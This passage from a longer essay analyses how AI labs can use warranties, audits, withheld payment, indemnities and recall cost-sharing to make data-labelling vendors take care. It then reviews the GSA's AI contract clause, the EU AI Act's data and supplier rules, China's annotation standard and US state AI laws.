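A warranty is a promise about the work that can still bind the vendor after the lab accepts it. It is most useful for facts that the vendor knows and the lab can't easily see, such as whether workers have the degrees they claim or whether they used a chatbot. A warranty should cover cases like the programme Scale AI ran for Google, in which a former manager said nobody verified degrees. But service contracts often promise only work of a professional standard and limit the remedy to redoing the work. A lab gains little from 1,000 corrected labels if it has already released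 a model trained on the wrong ones. It would do better to ask the vendor to make specific promises and pay a share of the cost of retraining.

### Seeing how the vendor works

An audit right lets the lab inspect the vendor's records, staff or premises. Suppose the lab inspects one delivery in ten and drops the vendor if it finds no record of the pharmacist's review. Skipping the review then carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000 in future profit, whether or not the batch contains a defect. That is an average cost of $50,000 from audits alone. Even if the lab inspected only one delivery in 25, the average cost would be $20,000. Audits are a strong deterrent here because a missing review is much more common than a traced defect.

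This only works if the inspector can tell a real review from a signature, for example by checking whether the pharmacist caught planted mistakes.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because a large vendor works for several competing labs, and an inspector from one might see another's guidelines. This gives the vendor a good reason to refuse inspection, but refusing also protects it from scrutiny. An outside auditor could instead inspect the records and tell the lab only whether the reviews took place. The vendor shouldn't choose or pay that auditor, for the same reason that factories in Gujarat shouldn't have chosen their own auditors.

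A contract can limit subcontracting, so that the care a vendor promises isn't left to somebody else without conditions. The lab can require the vendor to name its subcontractors, ask before adding one, and impose the same terms on them through a flow-down clause. These terms get weaker further down the chain because the subcontractor's agreement is with the vendor. The lab usually has to rely on the vendor to enforce it, and the vendor may not want to lose a cheap supplier. A vendor can also hire thousands of freelancers without calling them subcontractors, so the contract has to cover them too.

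An incident notice clause obliges the vendor to tell the lab about a problem within a set time, but penalties elsewhere in the contract may give the vendor more reason to keep quiet. Suppose a vendor discovers that some of its workers used the wrong guide. Redoing the work would cost $30,000, and reporting the problem would bring a 20% chance of losing $500,000 in future profit, for an expected total of $130,000. If the vendor keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the lab will trace the problem and drop it, for an expected cost of $50,000. If the lab promised not to drop a vendor over a mistake the vendor reported promptly, reporting would cost only the $30,000. The promise should exclude deliberate fraud, and also repeated mistakes, so that it doesn't protect vendors that never improve.

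### Making the vendor pay

If the vendor's fee is $300,000, the lab could hold back a fifth of it until it has tested the data. With the acceptance test that catches half of serious defects, holding back this money adds only $2,400 to the vendor's expected cost of skipping the review. The vendor in this example is much more worried about losing the client. Withheld payment matters more to a vendor that doesn't expect another contract.

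Withholding payment can also do damage. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so if its clients withheld a fifth, it would have about 13 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 33 to cover its other costs until they paid the rest. A smaller vendor might run out of cash or make its workers wait for their wages. A lab could also invent faults to avoid paying, so the contract needs to set clear conditions for releasing the money and name a neutral party to settle disputes.

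An indemnity is a promise to cover the lab's losses from a stated cause, such as the vendor's faulty data. Even if the vendor had to pay the full $1 million for every defect that the lab traced to it, skipping the review would cost it only $12,000 on average. The vendor would pay nothing for the nine in ten defects that the lab didn't trace to it.

Vendors also want a cap on what they may owe, often set at about a year's fees. With a $300,000 cap on the indemnity, skipping the review costs $6,400. Without a cap, a vendor would charge more or refuse the work, so caps are not simply a way of dodging responsibility. If the cap applies to bad safety data but not to leaks of confidential information, the vendor has more reason to protect the lab's secrets than the lab's users.

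Even without a cap, a vendor can't pay more than it has. In 2003, Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars to replace ignition coils supplied by Bremi. *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (Chao, 2007) reports that the recall cost Volkswagen $83 million, about twice Bremi's annual revenue. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof. A data vendor with a few dozen staff and a famous client could easily be in the same position, and would have little reason to worry about the part of a loss it couldn't pay.

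### Sharing the cost of a recall

Car makers often ask suppliers to share the cost of recalls. Chao's dissertation studies how to divide this cost so that both firms take care. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) is an article based on the dissertation.

In the model, a manufacturer and a supplier each make one part of a product. Each can spend money beforehand to make its part fail less often, but neither can see what the other spends. The first failure leads to a recall of everything sold. If the two parts fail at yearly rates a and b, the chance of a recall within a year is 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ = a + b.

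In an AI version with invented numbers, the lab and the vendor can each make a mistake that forces the lab to recall the chatbot and retrain it, at a cost of $1 million. Without any prevention, each firm's mistakes would force a recall about once every two years (a = b = 0.5). Cutting its rate by a fraction e costs a firm $300,000 × (−ln(1 − e) − e), a form that Chao also uses. Halving the rate costs about $58,000, and cutting it by 90% costs about $421,000. For now, investigating the cause of a recall is free. The table shows what happens when each firm minimises its own costs.

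| Who pays for a recall | Chance of a recall within a year | Both firms' spending on prevention | Expected recall cost plus prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 54% | $40,000 | $584,000 |
| Each firm pays half | 51% | $32,000 | $540,000 |
| The firm at fault | 37% | $146,000 | $511,000 |
| Best joint choice, for comparison | 39% | $118,000 | $509,000 |

When the lab pays for everything, the vendor spends nothing on prevention. The lab also spends less than would be best for the two firms together, because the vendor's mistakes may force a recall however careful the lab is. When each firm pays half, both spend too little on prevention because each free rides on the other.

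When whoever is at fault pays the whole cost, the firms do slightly too much to prevent mistakes, because each gains partly by shifting the cost to the other. Suppose the vendor prevents a mistake of its own, but one of the lab's mistakes forces a recall later in the year. The vendor has saved $1 million, but the two firms together have saved nothing, because a recall happened anyway.

Chao gives two ways to correct this. The first is selective root-cause analysis. If the failure happens before a set date T, the firms investigate and the one at fault pays everything. After that date they don't investigate, and the supplier pays a fixed share R. When investigations are free, the right terms are:

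- R = b/Λ, the supplier's share of the combined failure rate
- T = −ln(1 − Λe^(−Λ))/Λ, as a fraction of the contract period

Both formulas use each firm's failure rate under the best joint choice. In the example this rate is 0.248 for both firms, so Λ is 0.496, R is one half and T is 0.72 of a year. The firms would investigate any failure that occurs in roughly the first 8.7 months and split the cost of later ones equally. Paying half the cost of late recalls weakens each firm's incentive just enough to remove the excess spending.

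The second way is for the firms to investigate every recall and have the one at fault pay most of the cost, but not all. In the example, the right split is about 89% for the firm at fault and 11% for the other.

Both contracts bring the chance of a recall to 39%, the best level for the firms jointly, but under the selective contract the firms would investigate in 30% of years instead of 39%. If an investigation cost $50,000, they would save about $4,500 a year on average. Including that cost would slightly change the ideal terms, but Chao, Iravani and Savaskan also find that the selective contract brings higher profits.

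These contracts are best only for the two firms. If a defect also harms users in ways that neither firm pays for, the simple rule that the firm at fault pays may be better for society because it leads to more care. In the example, the extra care lowers the chance of a recall by 2.6 percentage points and costs about $1,700 more. Society benefits on balance if each recall involves more than about $65,000 of harm to users that neither firm pays for.

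Chao also compared the contracts in 17,280 simulated cases, with terms that maximised the manufacturer's profit. On average, costs exceeded those of the best joint choice by 0.39% under selective analysis, 0.76% under a fixed split, and 37.1% under partial sharing. The fixed split therefore did almost as well as selective analysis on average, which is encouraging for a lab that would find investigations expensive. But in the worst case, the failure rate was more than three times the best rate under the fixed split, and a little over twice the best rate under selective analysis.

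### Buying from a vendor of unknown quality

In the cases so far, each firm knows how reliable the other is. A lab hiring a new vendor may not know this, and an unreliable vendor has no reason to admit its faults. Chao's solution is for the buyer to offer a menu of contracts and let the supplier choose.

A lab can learn how reliable a vendor is by offering it a choice of contracts. Suppose the vendor's work has either a 10% or a 40% chance of causing a $1 million recall, and only the vendor knows which. The lab offers a fee of $200,000 with no share of the recall cost, or a fee of $300,000 if the vendor pays half. A reliable vendor would expect to pay $50,000 for recalls under the second offer, so it expects to be $50,000 better off and takes it. An unreliable vendor would expect to pay $200,000, which would leave it $100,000 worse off, so it takes the first.

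In 5,400 simulated cases, the menu cut the manufacturer's cost by 13.2% on average, compared with a single cautious contract. This was about 92% of what it could have saved if it had known the supplier's quality from the start. The product's failure rate also fell by 12.5% on average. The menu helped most with a new product and an unfamiliar supplier, especially when the manufacturer's own work was good. A lab trying a new vendor on a new kind of data may be in this position.

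For safety data, the menu has a drawback: it gives the vendor most likely to cause harm the least reason to improve. The unreliable supplier always gets the smaller share of the cost, and if such suppliers are rare, the manufacturer may do best by giving them no share at all. A lab could instead use the menu as a screening test and give its overdose questions only to vendors that accept a share of the cost. The method also assumes that a vendor knows how good its own work is, and a vendor that doesn't check its workers may not know.

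### When nobody can find the cause

In Chao's model, investigations always identify the firm at fault, and a failure never has two causes. Neither assumption holds for AI data work, because methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data are unreliable, and two datasets that are harmless separately can do harm together.

A contract that makes the blamed firm pay the whole cost of a recall can still work if investigators sometimes blame the wrong firm. If they are wrong 11% of the time, each firm pays, on average, 89% of the cost when it is at fault and 11% when it isn't, the same split as under the partial-sharing contract. If the firms consider only average costs, they will then take the ideal amount of care. If investigators are wrong 30% of the time, the chance of a recall rises to 44%. At 50%, blame is random and the chance rises to 51%, the same as when the firms split every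 recall equally. Chao expects that above some error rate, a fixed split without investigations is better.

A bigger danger is that the errors all favor the lab, since only the lab has the training records. A lab that could always blame its vendor would have no financial reason to correct its own guide. The contract should therefore let an independent expert examine the records.

Still, a cost-sharing contract gives the firms a reason to investigate. Chao reports that when Lenovo recalled 205,000 laptop batteries in 2007, neither Lenovo nor its supplier, Sanyo, knew at first why the batteries overheated. A detailed investigation began only when Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the $17 million cost.

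The model also covers only one supplier. *Failure risk and quality cost management* (Yim, 2011) studies a buyer that can divide an order among several suppliers whose defects appear only after sale, but leaves cost sharing among them to future research. In Yim's model, damage to the buyer's reputation grows with the square of the number of failures, so splitting the order can reduce the expected damage. Suppose one vendor has a 10% chance of delivering 100 bad items. The square of the number of bad items then averages 1,000. If two vendors each do half the work and have independent 10% chances of delivering 50 bad items, the average falls to 550, but the chance of at least one bad batch rises from 10% to 19%. Splitting is therefore a poor defence against tampering, because a single bad batch may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

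For a lab with several vendors and no reliable way to find causes, the audit is the most practical of these tools.

### What happened when the US government tried a flow-down clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for buying AI, numbered 552.239-7001. The process shows how hard it is, even for a very large customer, to pass duties down an AI supply chain.

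In March 2026, GSA circulated a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities, and many contractors could not have guaranteed that they complied. It also gave the government a licence to use the AI system for any lawful government purpose, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* points out.

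On 17 June, GSA published a revision that covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a set of criteria and narrowed the licence. It also added "Data" to the title, though Venable thought that many terms still controlled the system itself. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe four new flow-down clauses, one for each role in the supply chain:

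- LLM developers
- LLM system operators
- LLM system integrators, which configure a model for the customer
- LLM service providers

A company with several roles would receive several clauses. The main contractor could pass the duties on to suppliers by contract or obtain signed statements, called attestations, that the suppliers had met them. Attestations are easier to get but only as reliable as the supplier making them. Letson and colleagues warned that obligations could reach firms far from the main contract, including services that fine-tune models.

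Contractors objected that they could not make their suppliers comply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors integrate or use a commercial model, and lack the access or bargaining power to change how its provider works. For example, the clause would have required contractors to certify whether someone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, which providers typically don't tell customers. The coalition wanted an exemption for contractors whose provider refused to cooperate. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A contractor that uses such a model may have no agreement with the developer to add a clause to.

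Small contractors can't rewrite a large lab's terms, so the objection is fair in their case. But the exemption would have rewarded providers for refusing to cooperate and left the government with nobody to hold accountable. If contractors remain responsible, they have a reason to choose models from providers that share information.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares it with the June draft and explains that GSA rejected fixed duties for each role.

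| Term | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An LLM will process government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying a system in which an LLM is a material feature, and its data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it |
| Suppliers that receive duties | Firms in any of the four roles | Firms that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM and handle government data |
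| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any that affect a firm handling government data | Those that affect an LLM used in the contract and may affect government data |
| Cap on decommissioning costs when the government ends a contract for cause | A percentage left blank | 25% of the affected order |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports the 25% cap and quotes an Nvidia executive who argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's policy is close to this. The main contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it has no general exemption from responsibility, even if it doesn't control the model.

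The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations and that officials may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says GSA planned to include it in its large schedule of standing contracts from 6 November. Formal rulemaking will bring another round of public comment, so the terms could change again.

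Most of the clause protects government data. A contractor may not train models on the data without permission, must keep it separate from other customers' data, and must normally delete it when the contract ends. Only a few terms concern the model's behaviour. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government can run automated tests for safety and bias, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

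A data vendor that labelled overdose answers before the government bought the chatbot will normally have handled no government data, so the contractor doesn't have to pass the clause on to it. The contractor could meet the safety terms without knowing the vendor existed. The June draft came closer to covering such vendors because it applied to firms based on their role, but it too was mainly about data.

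The notice terms also have a weakness that any vendor could exploit. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it, so it can avoid having to report by not looking for violations. Some of the safety language is also vague, which makes it hard for a supplier to meet reliably. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means in the government's tests.

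Labs usually have more power over data vendors than these contractors have over labs, though less over a vendor as busy as Mercor.

### Guidance for buyers, and rights they don't use

Two documents from the nonprofit Partnership on AI can give labs some help in writing better contract terms. *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* announces the final versions of both. The Vendor Engagement Guidance helps companies that buy data work question vendors about how they treat workers, and the Transparency Template lists what these companies should monitor and publish about their practices.

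Both are mainly about working conditions, but working conditions also affect safety. For example, a buyer that asks how long workers get for each task, and whether they lose pay for going over that time, may discover that its own deadlines encourage skimming. It could then put a minimum time per task in the contract.

It is unclear how many companies use the guidance. Partnership on AI developed the documents in conversation with companies and worker advocates, but its announcement gives no adoption figures and names no company that has committed to them. Google DeepMind worked with the organisation on its earlier policy for data workers, so at least one major lab has taken such advice. The documents are voluntary, and buyers face no penalty for ignoring them. Partnership on AI is also supporting a separate project by Business for Social Responsibility, which plans an industry working group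 and a human rights assessment of the sector.

A lab may also fail to use the rights it already has. Audits take staff time, and rejecting a batch can delay a training run. Suppose a full check would delay training by two weeks, costing the lab $500,000 in lost sales, and the batch has a 10% chance of containing a $1 million defect. The lab will skip the full check, which would save it at most $100,000 on average. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often labs make this choice, but competition between them makes it tempting. A vendor that expects a lab to skip checks will treat the audit clause as a formality.

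The lab could commit itself to an audit by making payment and training depend on its completion, and by requiring a senior safety manager's signature for any exception. But it can usually change a private contract whenever the vendor agrees. The EU's AI Act requires a written agreement with certain suppliers, but the lab and vendor choose most of the terms discussed here. The person who asks the chatbot about an overdose isn't a party to the contract, and normally can't object if the lab skips the audit.

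## What do regulations require of vendors and labs?

A regulation can protect someone who asks a chatbot about an overdose, even though she has no say in the contract between the lab and the vendor. The two companies can't exempt themselves from a regulation the way they can agree to drop a pharmacist's review from their contract. Most of the rules that mention data work bind the company that puts the AI on the market, so they affect a vendor only if that company passes them on.

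### What the EU's AI Act says about labelling

The AI Act's strictest rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services. A system that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first is high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone asks it about an overdose. Suppose a medical software company builds an emergency triage system on the lab's model and hires a data vendor to label example overdose cases. The company is the system's "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

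Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for the data behind a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the current text, the training, validation and testing datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also have suitable practices for managing the data, including its annotation and labelling.

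The provider must also consider where the data came from, what is missing from it, and what the provider assumes it measures. Examining that assumption could have exposed a problem with the safety part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and later developers treated the other answer as safe, even though it could be harmful too. A developer that had to write down what each label meant would have been more likely to notice this.

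Article 10 doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of labels to check. It also lets a provider meet the quality requirements across a combination of datasets instead of in each one. This makes sense for coverage, because one vendor can supply cases about children and another cases about adults, but it could hide a careless vendor. If three vendors each label 10,000 cases, and one gets 6% wrong while the others get 1.5% wrong, the combined error rate is only 3%.

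### The written agreement with suppliers

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

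The article doesn't mention data vendors, but Recital 88, part of the Act's introductory explanation, makes it likely that they count. The recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to supplies for training, retraining, testing and evaluating models, and for "other aspects of model development". Labelling and red-team firms both seem to fit this description. A vendor could still argue that its labels went into training and are not themselves "used or integrated" in the finished system, as the article requires. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it doesn't itself create duties.

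Even if the article covers a vendor, the agreement is about information and help, not the quality of the work, so a vendor could satisfy it with accurate records of careless labelling. The recital adds that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, and a vendor might cite this as a reason not to describe its checks or name its subcontractors.

The duty doesn't apply to third parties that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are releasing a general-purpose AI model. If a public dataset counts as a component, its publisher would not need an agreement with every company that downloads it, which is sensible because a volunteer project can't negotiate with thousands of users. The provider must still meet Article 10, so it would have to investigate the dataset without a promise of help from its makers.

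The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms that companies could use free of charge. These would most help small providers, which may otherwise have to accept whatever a large vendor offers.

### Who pays if the vendor fails?

If the vendor mislabels the overdose cases and the triage system breaks the rules as a result, the authorities would fine the triage company. The Act, as passed in 2024, allows fines on providers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also allows such fines on importers, distributors and companies that use high-risk systems, but it does not list their suppliers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of this year's amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, mentions no new fine for suppliers.

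The vendor therefore shares the duty to make a written agreement but faces no fine from this list if it refuses to help. The triage company could try to recover its loss from the vendor under their contract. But an indemnity capped at a fee of €300,000 would cover only 2% of a €15 million fine, and national law may not let one company pass a fine on to another. The fine goes to the state, so an injured patient would have to seek compensation separately, for example under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

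A vendor could become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Labelling data for someone else's system doesn't involve any of these.

The arrangement still gives the triage company a strong reason to check the vendor's work. But the fine makes the vendor careful only if it leads the triage company to audit the vendor, offer it bonuses or threaten to leave.

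### The 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas explains that it sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

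The Commission proposed that the rules apply once technical standards and other compliance tools were available, or by a final deadline. The Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for even if the standards are late.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A triage system first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years with training data that nobody has checked against Article 10. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Regulators may have to decide whether retraining on a new vendor's data counts as such a change.

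Another amendment applies when somebody else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one. The company must provide enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. If a hospital turned a lab's chatbot into a triage system, for example, the lab would have to disclose any dangerous answers about overdoses that it knew the chatbot gave. The lab can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

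### Getting information through the chain

Since the duties haven't started, nobody can yet measure how well Article 25(4) works. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) considers how it could work. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from narrow duties on suppliers. CERRE says these companies are not responsible for the paper's contents.

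The first difficulty is that a provider may not know who its suppliers' suppliers are. The triage company has a contract with the lab, but not with the five vendors that sold the lab its training data. Schnurr compares two ways for the triage company to get the vendors' information. It could make an agreement directly with every supplier, or each firm could collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on.

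If ten companies build high-risk systems on the lab's model and each signs direct agreements with the lab and all five vendors, they would need 60 contracts. Passing information along the chain would require only 15, ten between the lab and its customers and five between the lab and its vendors. Schnurr prefers the chain because it uses contracts that firms already have.

Schnurr would also limit the duty under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, a firm could owe information to a company it had never heard of. But this limit would leave out the vendors that labelled data for the lab's general model, even if one of their mistakes later affected the triage system. Their duties would depend on their contracts with the lab, and a lab that never asked its vendors for records couldn't pass any on. Schnurr acknowledges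 that the article says little about this part of the chain.

Schnurr suggests that suppliers of data could tell the provider:

- what type of data they supplied and what it generally contains
- what they did to check and improve its quality
- how they managed the data at each stage
- any quality measurements, known gaps and results of tests for bias, where available

The triage company would learn more from this than from a file of finished labels. But the list doesn't specifically include the workers' instructions, the time they had for each item or the names of subcontractors. A vendor could also report that it had checked the labels without revealing that the reviewers had skimmed. Schnurr presents these categories as initial proposals, so the AI Office could still recommend more detailed ones.

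Some information is too sensitive to give to a customer. Schnurr suggests that firms could publish general facts, exchange confidential ones privately, and show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The Act currently provides no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the provider, so this option would need official guidance.

Suppliers also need protection from unlimited requests. Schnurr would require each request to relate to a specific duty under the Act, and would allow broader requests to suppliers whose work affects the system's risks more. By this test, the triage company could ask a lot about labels that determine who gets urgent care, but little about labels that only identify a document's language.

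Firms would share information in two ways: vendors would warn customers about mistakes they discovered after delivery, and customers investigating an accident would ask vendors for the records they needed. Getting those records is likely to be harder. A provider must report and investigate serious incidents, but its suppliers have to help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may break down when it matters most. A vendor that hands over its records after an accident may be giving its customer evidence that it was at fault.

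Suppliers may also try to avoid the duty altogether by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Schnurr would allow this unless their conduct showed that they knew about such a use and had accepted it. Under that rule, a vendor that advertised its medical labelling to makers of triage systems could not rely on a contract term forbidding medical use.

### What applies to the chatbot itself

The overdose chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, and the EU has separate rules for companies that make such models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 postponement doesn't affect them. A lab must keep technical documentation on its model, including where the training data came from and how the lab selected and filtered it. The lab must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

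Labs with the most advanced models must also test for and reduce serious large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. One way to show that they comply is to follow the voluntary code of practice, which includes rules on outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

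These rules include nothing like Article 10's standard for errors or Article 25(4)'s agreement with suppliers. A lab has to document its data, but no specific rule requires its preference labels to be correct. Dangerous advice that reaches one user at a time might not count as a large-scale risk. The documentation duty does give a lab some reason to ask its vendors for records, since it has to describe where the data came from.

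The documentation may also help the triage company. Schnurr suggests that requests under Article 25(4) could start from the code of practice's form for describing models, though a high-risk system may require more detail.

The amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both. The office can demand information and carry out inspections. Without this change, different authorities would have examined the model and a system built on it, such as a chatbot, and each might have missed a problem that arose from combining them.

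### China's rules for labelling

China has gone into much more detail about labelling, but its binding rules also apply to the company that offers the AI. These rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. When such a company uses human labellers, Article 8 requires it to write clear and workable labelling rules, train the workers and spot-check their accuracy. Officials can require the company to explain its labelling rules and data sources. They can also issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

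A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 goes further and deals with the firms that do the labelling. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body jointly issued it as *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025). The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

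The standard gives direct responsibility for the quality of the labels to the "organiser", the person or institution that organises the labellers. If a lab outsources the work, this would normally be the vendor. It is less clear who the organiser is when the vendor hires a subcontractor. The final text asks the organiser to do the following:

- Write separate rules for ordinary labelling and safety labelling, with examples of risky content and of wrong labels.
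- Make sure that workers have been trained and have passed a test on the rules, the software and how to recognise risks. Those who fail a later test lose their permission to work.
- Assign people to label, review, settle disagreements and supervise. The person who reviews a label can't be the person who made it.
- Have at least one reviewer approve every safety label.
- Check the results by random sampling, using labellers who did not work on that batch. Software can make the first check, but people must then sample its results.
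- Discard the whole batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail the check.
- Record who made and who corrected each faulty label, what it said before and after, and when both people worked on it.

A vendor that followed the standard should therefore be able to find out who entered and corrected a wrong dose. The standard also requires the labelling software to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct how someone processed the data.

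English-language accounts may describe an earlier version. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a translation of the draft that the Chinese authorities published for comment in April 2024, and several requirements changed before the final text.

| Subject | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety labels | At least 30% of labelled fine-tuning data | At least 3% of labelled data |
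| Separate roles | Nobody should have more than one role in a task | The labeller and the reviewer must be different people |
| Retraining and testing workers | Periodically | Periodically, or when the labelling rules change significantly |
| Who checks samples | Reviewers | Randomly chosen labellers from outside the batch |
| Labelling software | Secure and preferably Chinese-made | Secure, with no preference for Chinese-made software |
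| Share of failed safety labels that voids a batch | More than 5% | More than 5% |

The biggest change is the cut in safety labels. For a dataset of 100,000 labelled examples, the draft would have required 30,000 safety labels, while the final standard requires 3,000. SAMR doesn't explain the cut. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other organisations helped draft the final standard. More safety labels would have raised costs for companies like these three, but that doesn't prove they asked for the change. A small set of well-chosen labels could also be more useful than a large set of easy ones.

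The new retraining rule is an improvement for workers like Victoria, whose grading guides kept changing. A vendor that followed the standard would have to retrain and retest her after a major change, but the standard doesn't say who should pay for her time.

The 5% limit is weaker than it looks. It pools all kinds of safety labels, so a batch could pass even if overdose labels made up 4% of them and were all wrong. The limit is also a share of all the safety labels in the batch, not of those checked. Voiding a batch with 10,000 safety labels would take more than 500 failures, so under a literal reading, a firm that checked only 400 labels could never find enough. A sensible inspector would apply the percentage to the sample, but the standard doesn't set a minimum sample size.

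Requiring a reviewer to approve every safety label gives some protection against this. But the reviewer follows the organiser's rules, so an outdated dose in those rules could get past both the labeller and the reviewer. The two may also work for the same vendor, which has a reason to let doubtful work through. SAMR also intends the standard to help customers and outside assessors inspect labelling.

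Under the standard, safety includes political censorship. CSET notes that the draft covered physical safety and disinformation, but also criticism of Communist Party rule and content that makes China look bad. The final standard takes its list of 31 types of risk from a companion document, whose final version CSET translates in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The list includes harm to people's physical or mental health and inaccurate medical information, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image".

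SAMR recommends at least 200 safety labels for each risk, or at least 6,200 for a dataset covering all 31. The minimum is the same for harming the national image as for endangering someone's health. A vendor's pass rate under this standard would therefore be a poor measure of whether its workers can recognise dangerous advice. A worker might pass the check despite approving an outdated dose, or fail it for approving an accurate answer about a political scandal.

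The companion document also says that a company offering an AI service must not use commercial training data unless the seller can make commitments about the data's source, quality and safety and provide supporting material. The buyer must review those commitments, and assessors should examine at least a tenth of the buyer's purchase records. This requires more of a data seller than the EU's Article 25(4) does, because it covers the quality of the data as well as information about it.

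The companion document, GB/T 45654-2025, is also only recommended, but Chinese law requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The document is meant to support this process, so a company that ignored it might have trouble getting its service approved. But CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models so quickly. There is no public count of how many vendors follow either standard.

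### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Besides its whistleblower rules, it requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a lab could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

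New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has been amended to more closely match California's law. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws apply to companies that develop frontier models. A vendor doesn't become a developer by labelling data or selling an RL environment, so it doesn't have to publish a plan or report incidents. A lab might describe its vendors' work in its own plan if that work affects catastrophic risks, but neither law sets standards for labels or requires labs to have agreements with their label vendors.

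California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, is more directly about data. Developers of generative AI for the public must post a summary of the datasets behind it. The summary must cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the types of labels, for datasets that have them
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why

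Under this law, training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so preference data should count. But the developer doesn't have to publish who made the labels or what their error rate is. If a lab owns the labels it ordered from a vendor, it might name itself as the owner and never mention the vendor. The public could learn that the chatbot was trained on labelled medical answers without learning that the labellers had three minutes for each one.

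AB 2013 also applies only to developers, and it has no penalty of its own. The federal GSA clause covers some suppliers of AI to the government, but not a vendor that labelled training data and never handled government data.

### When the law does reach a vendor directly

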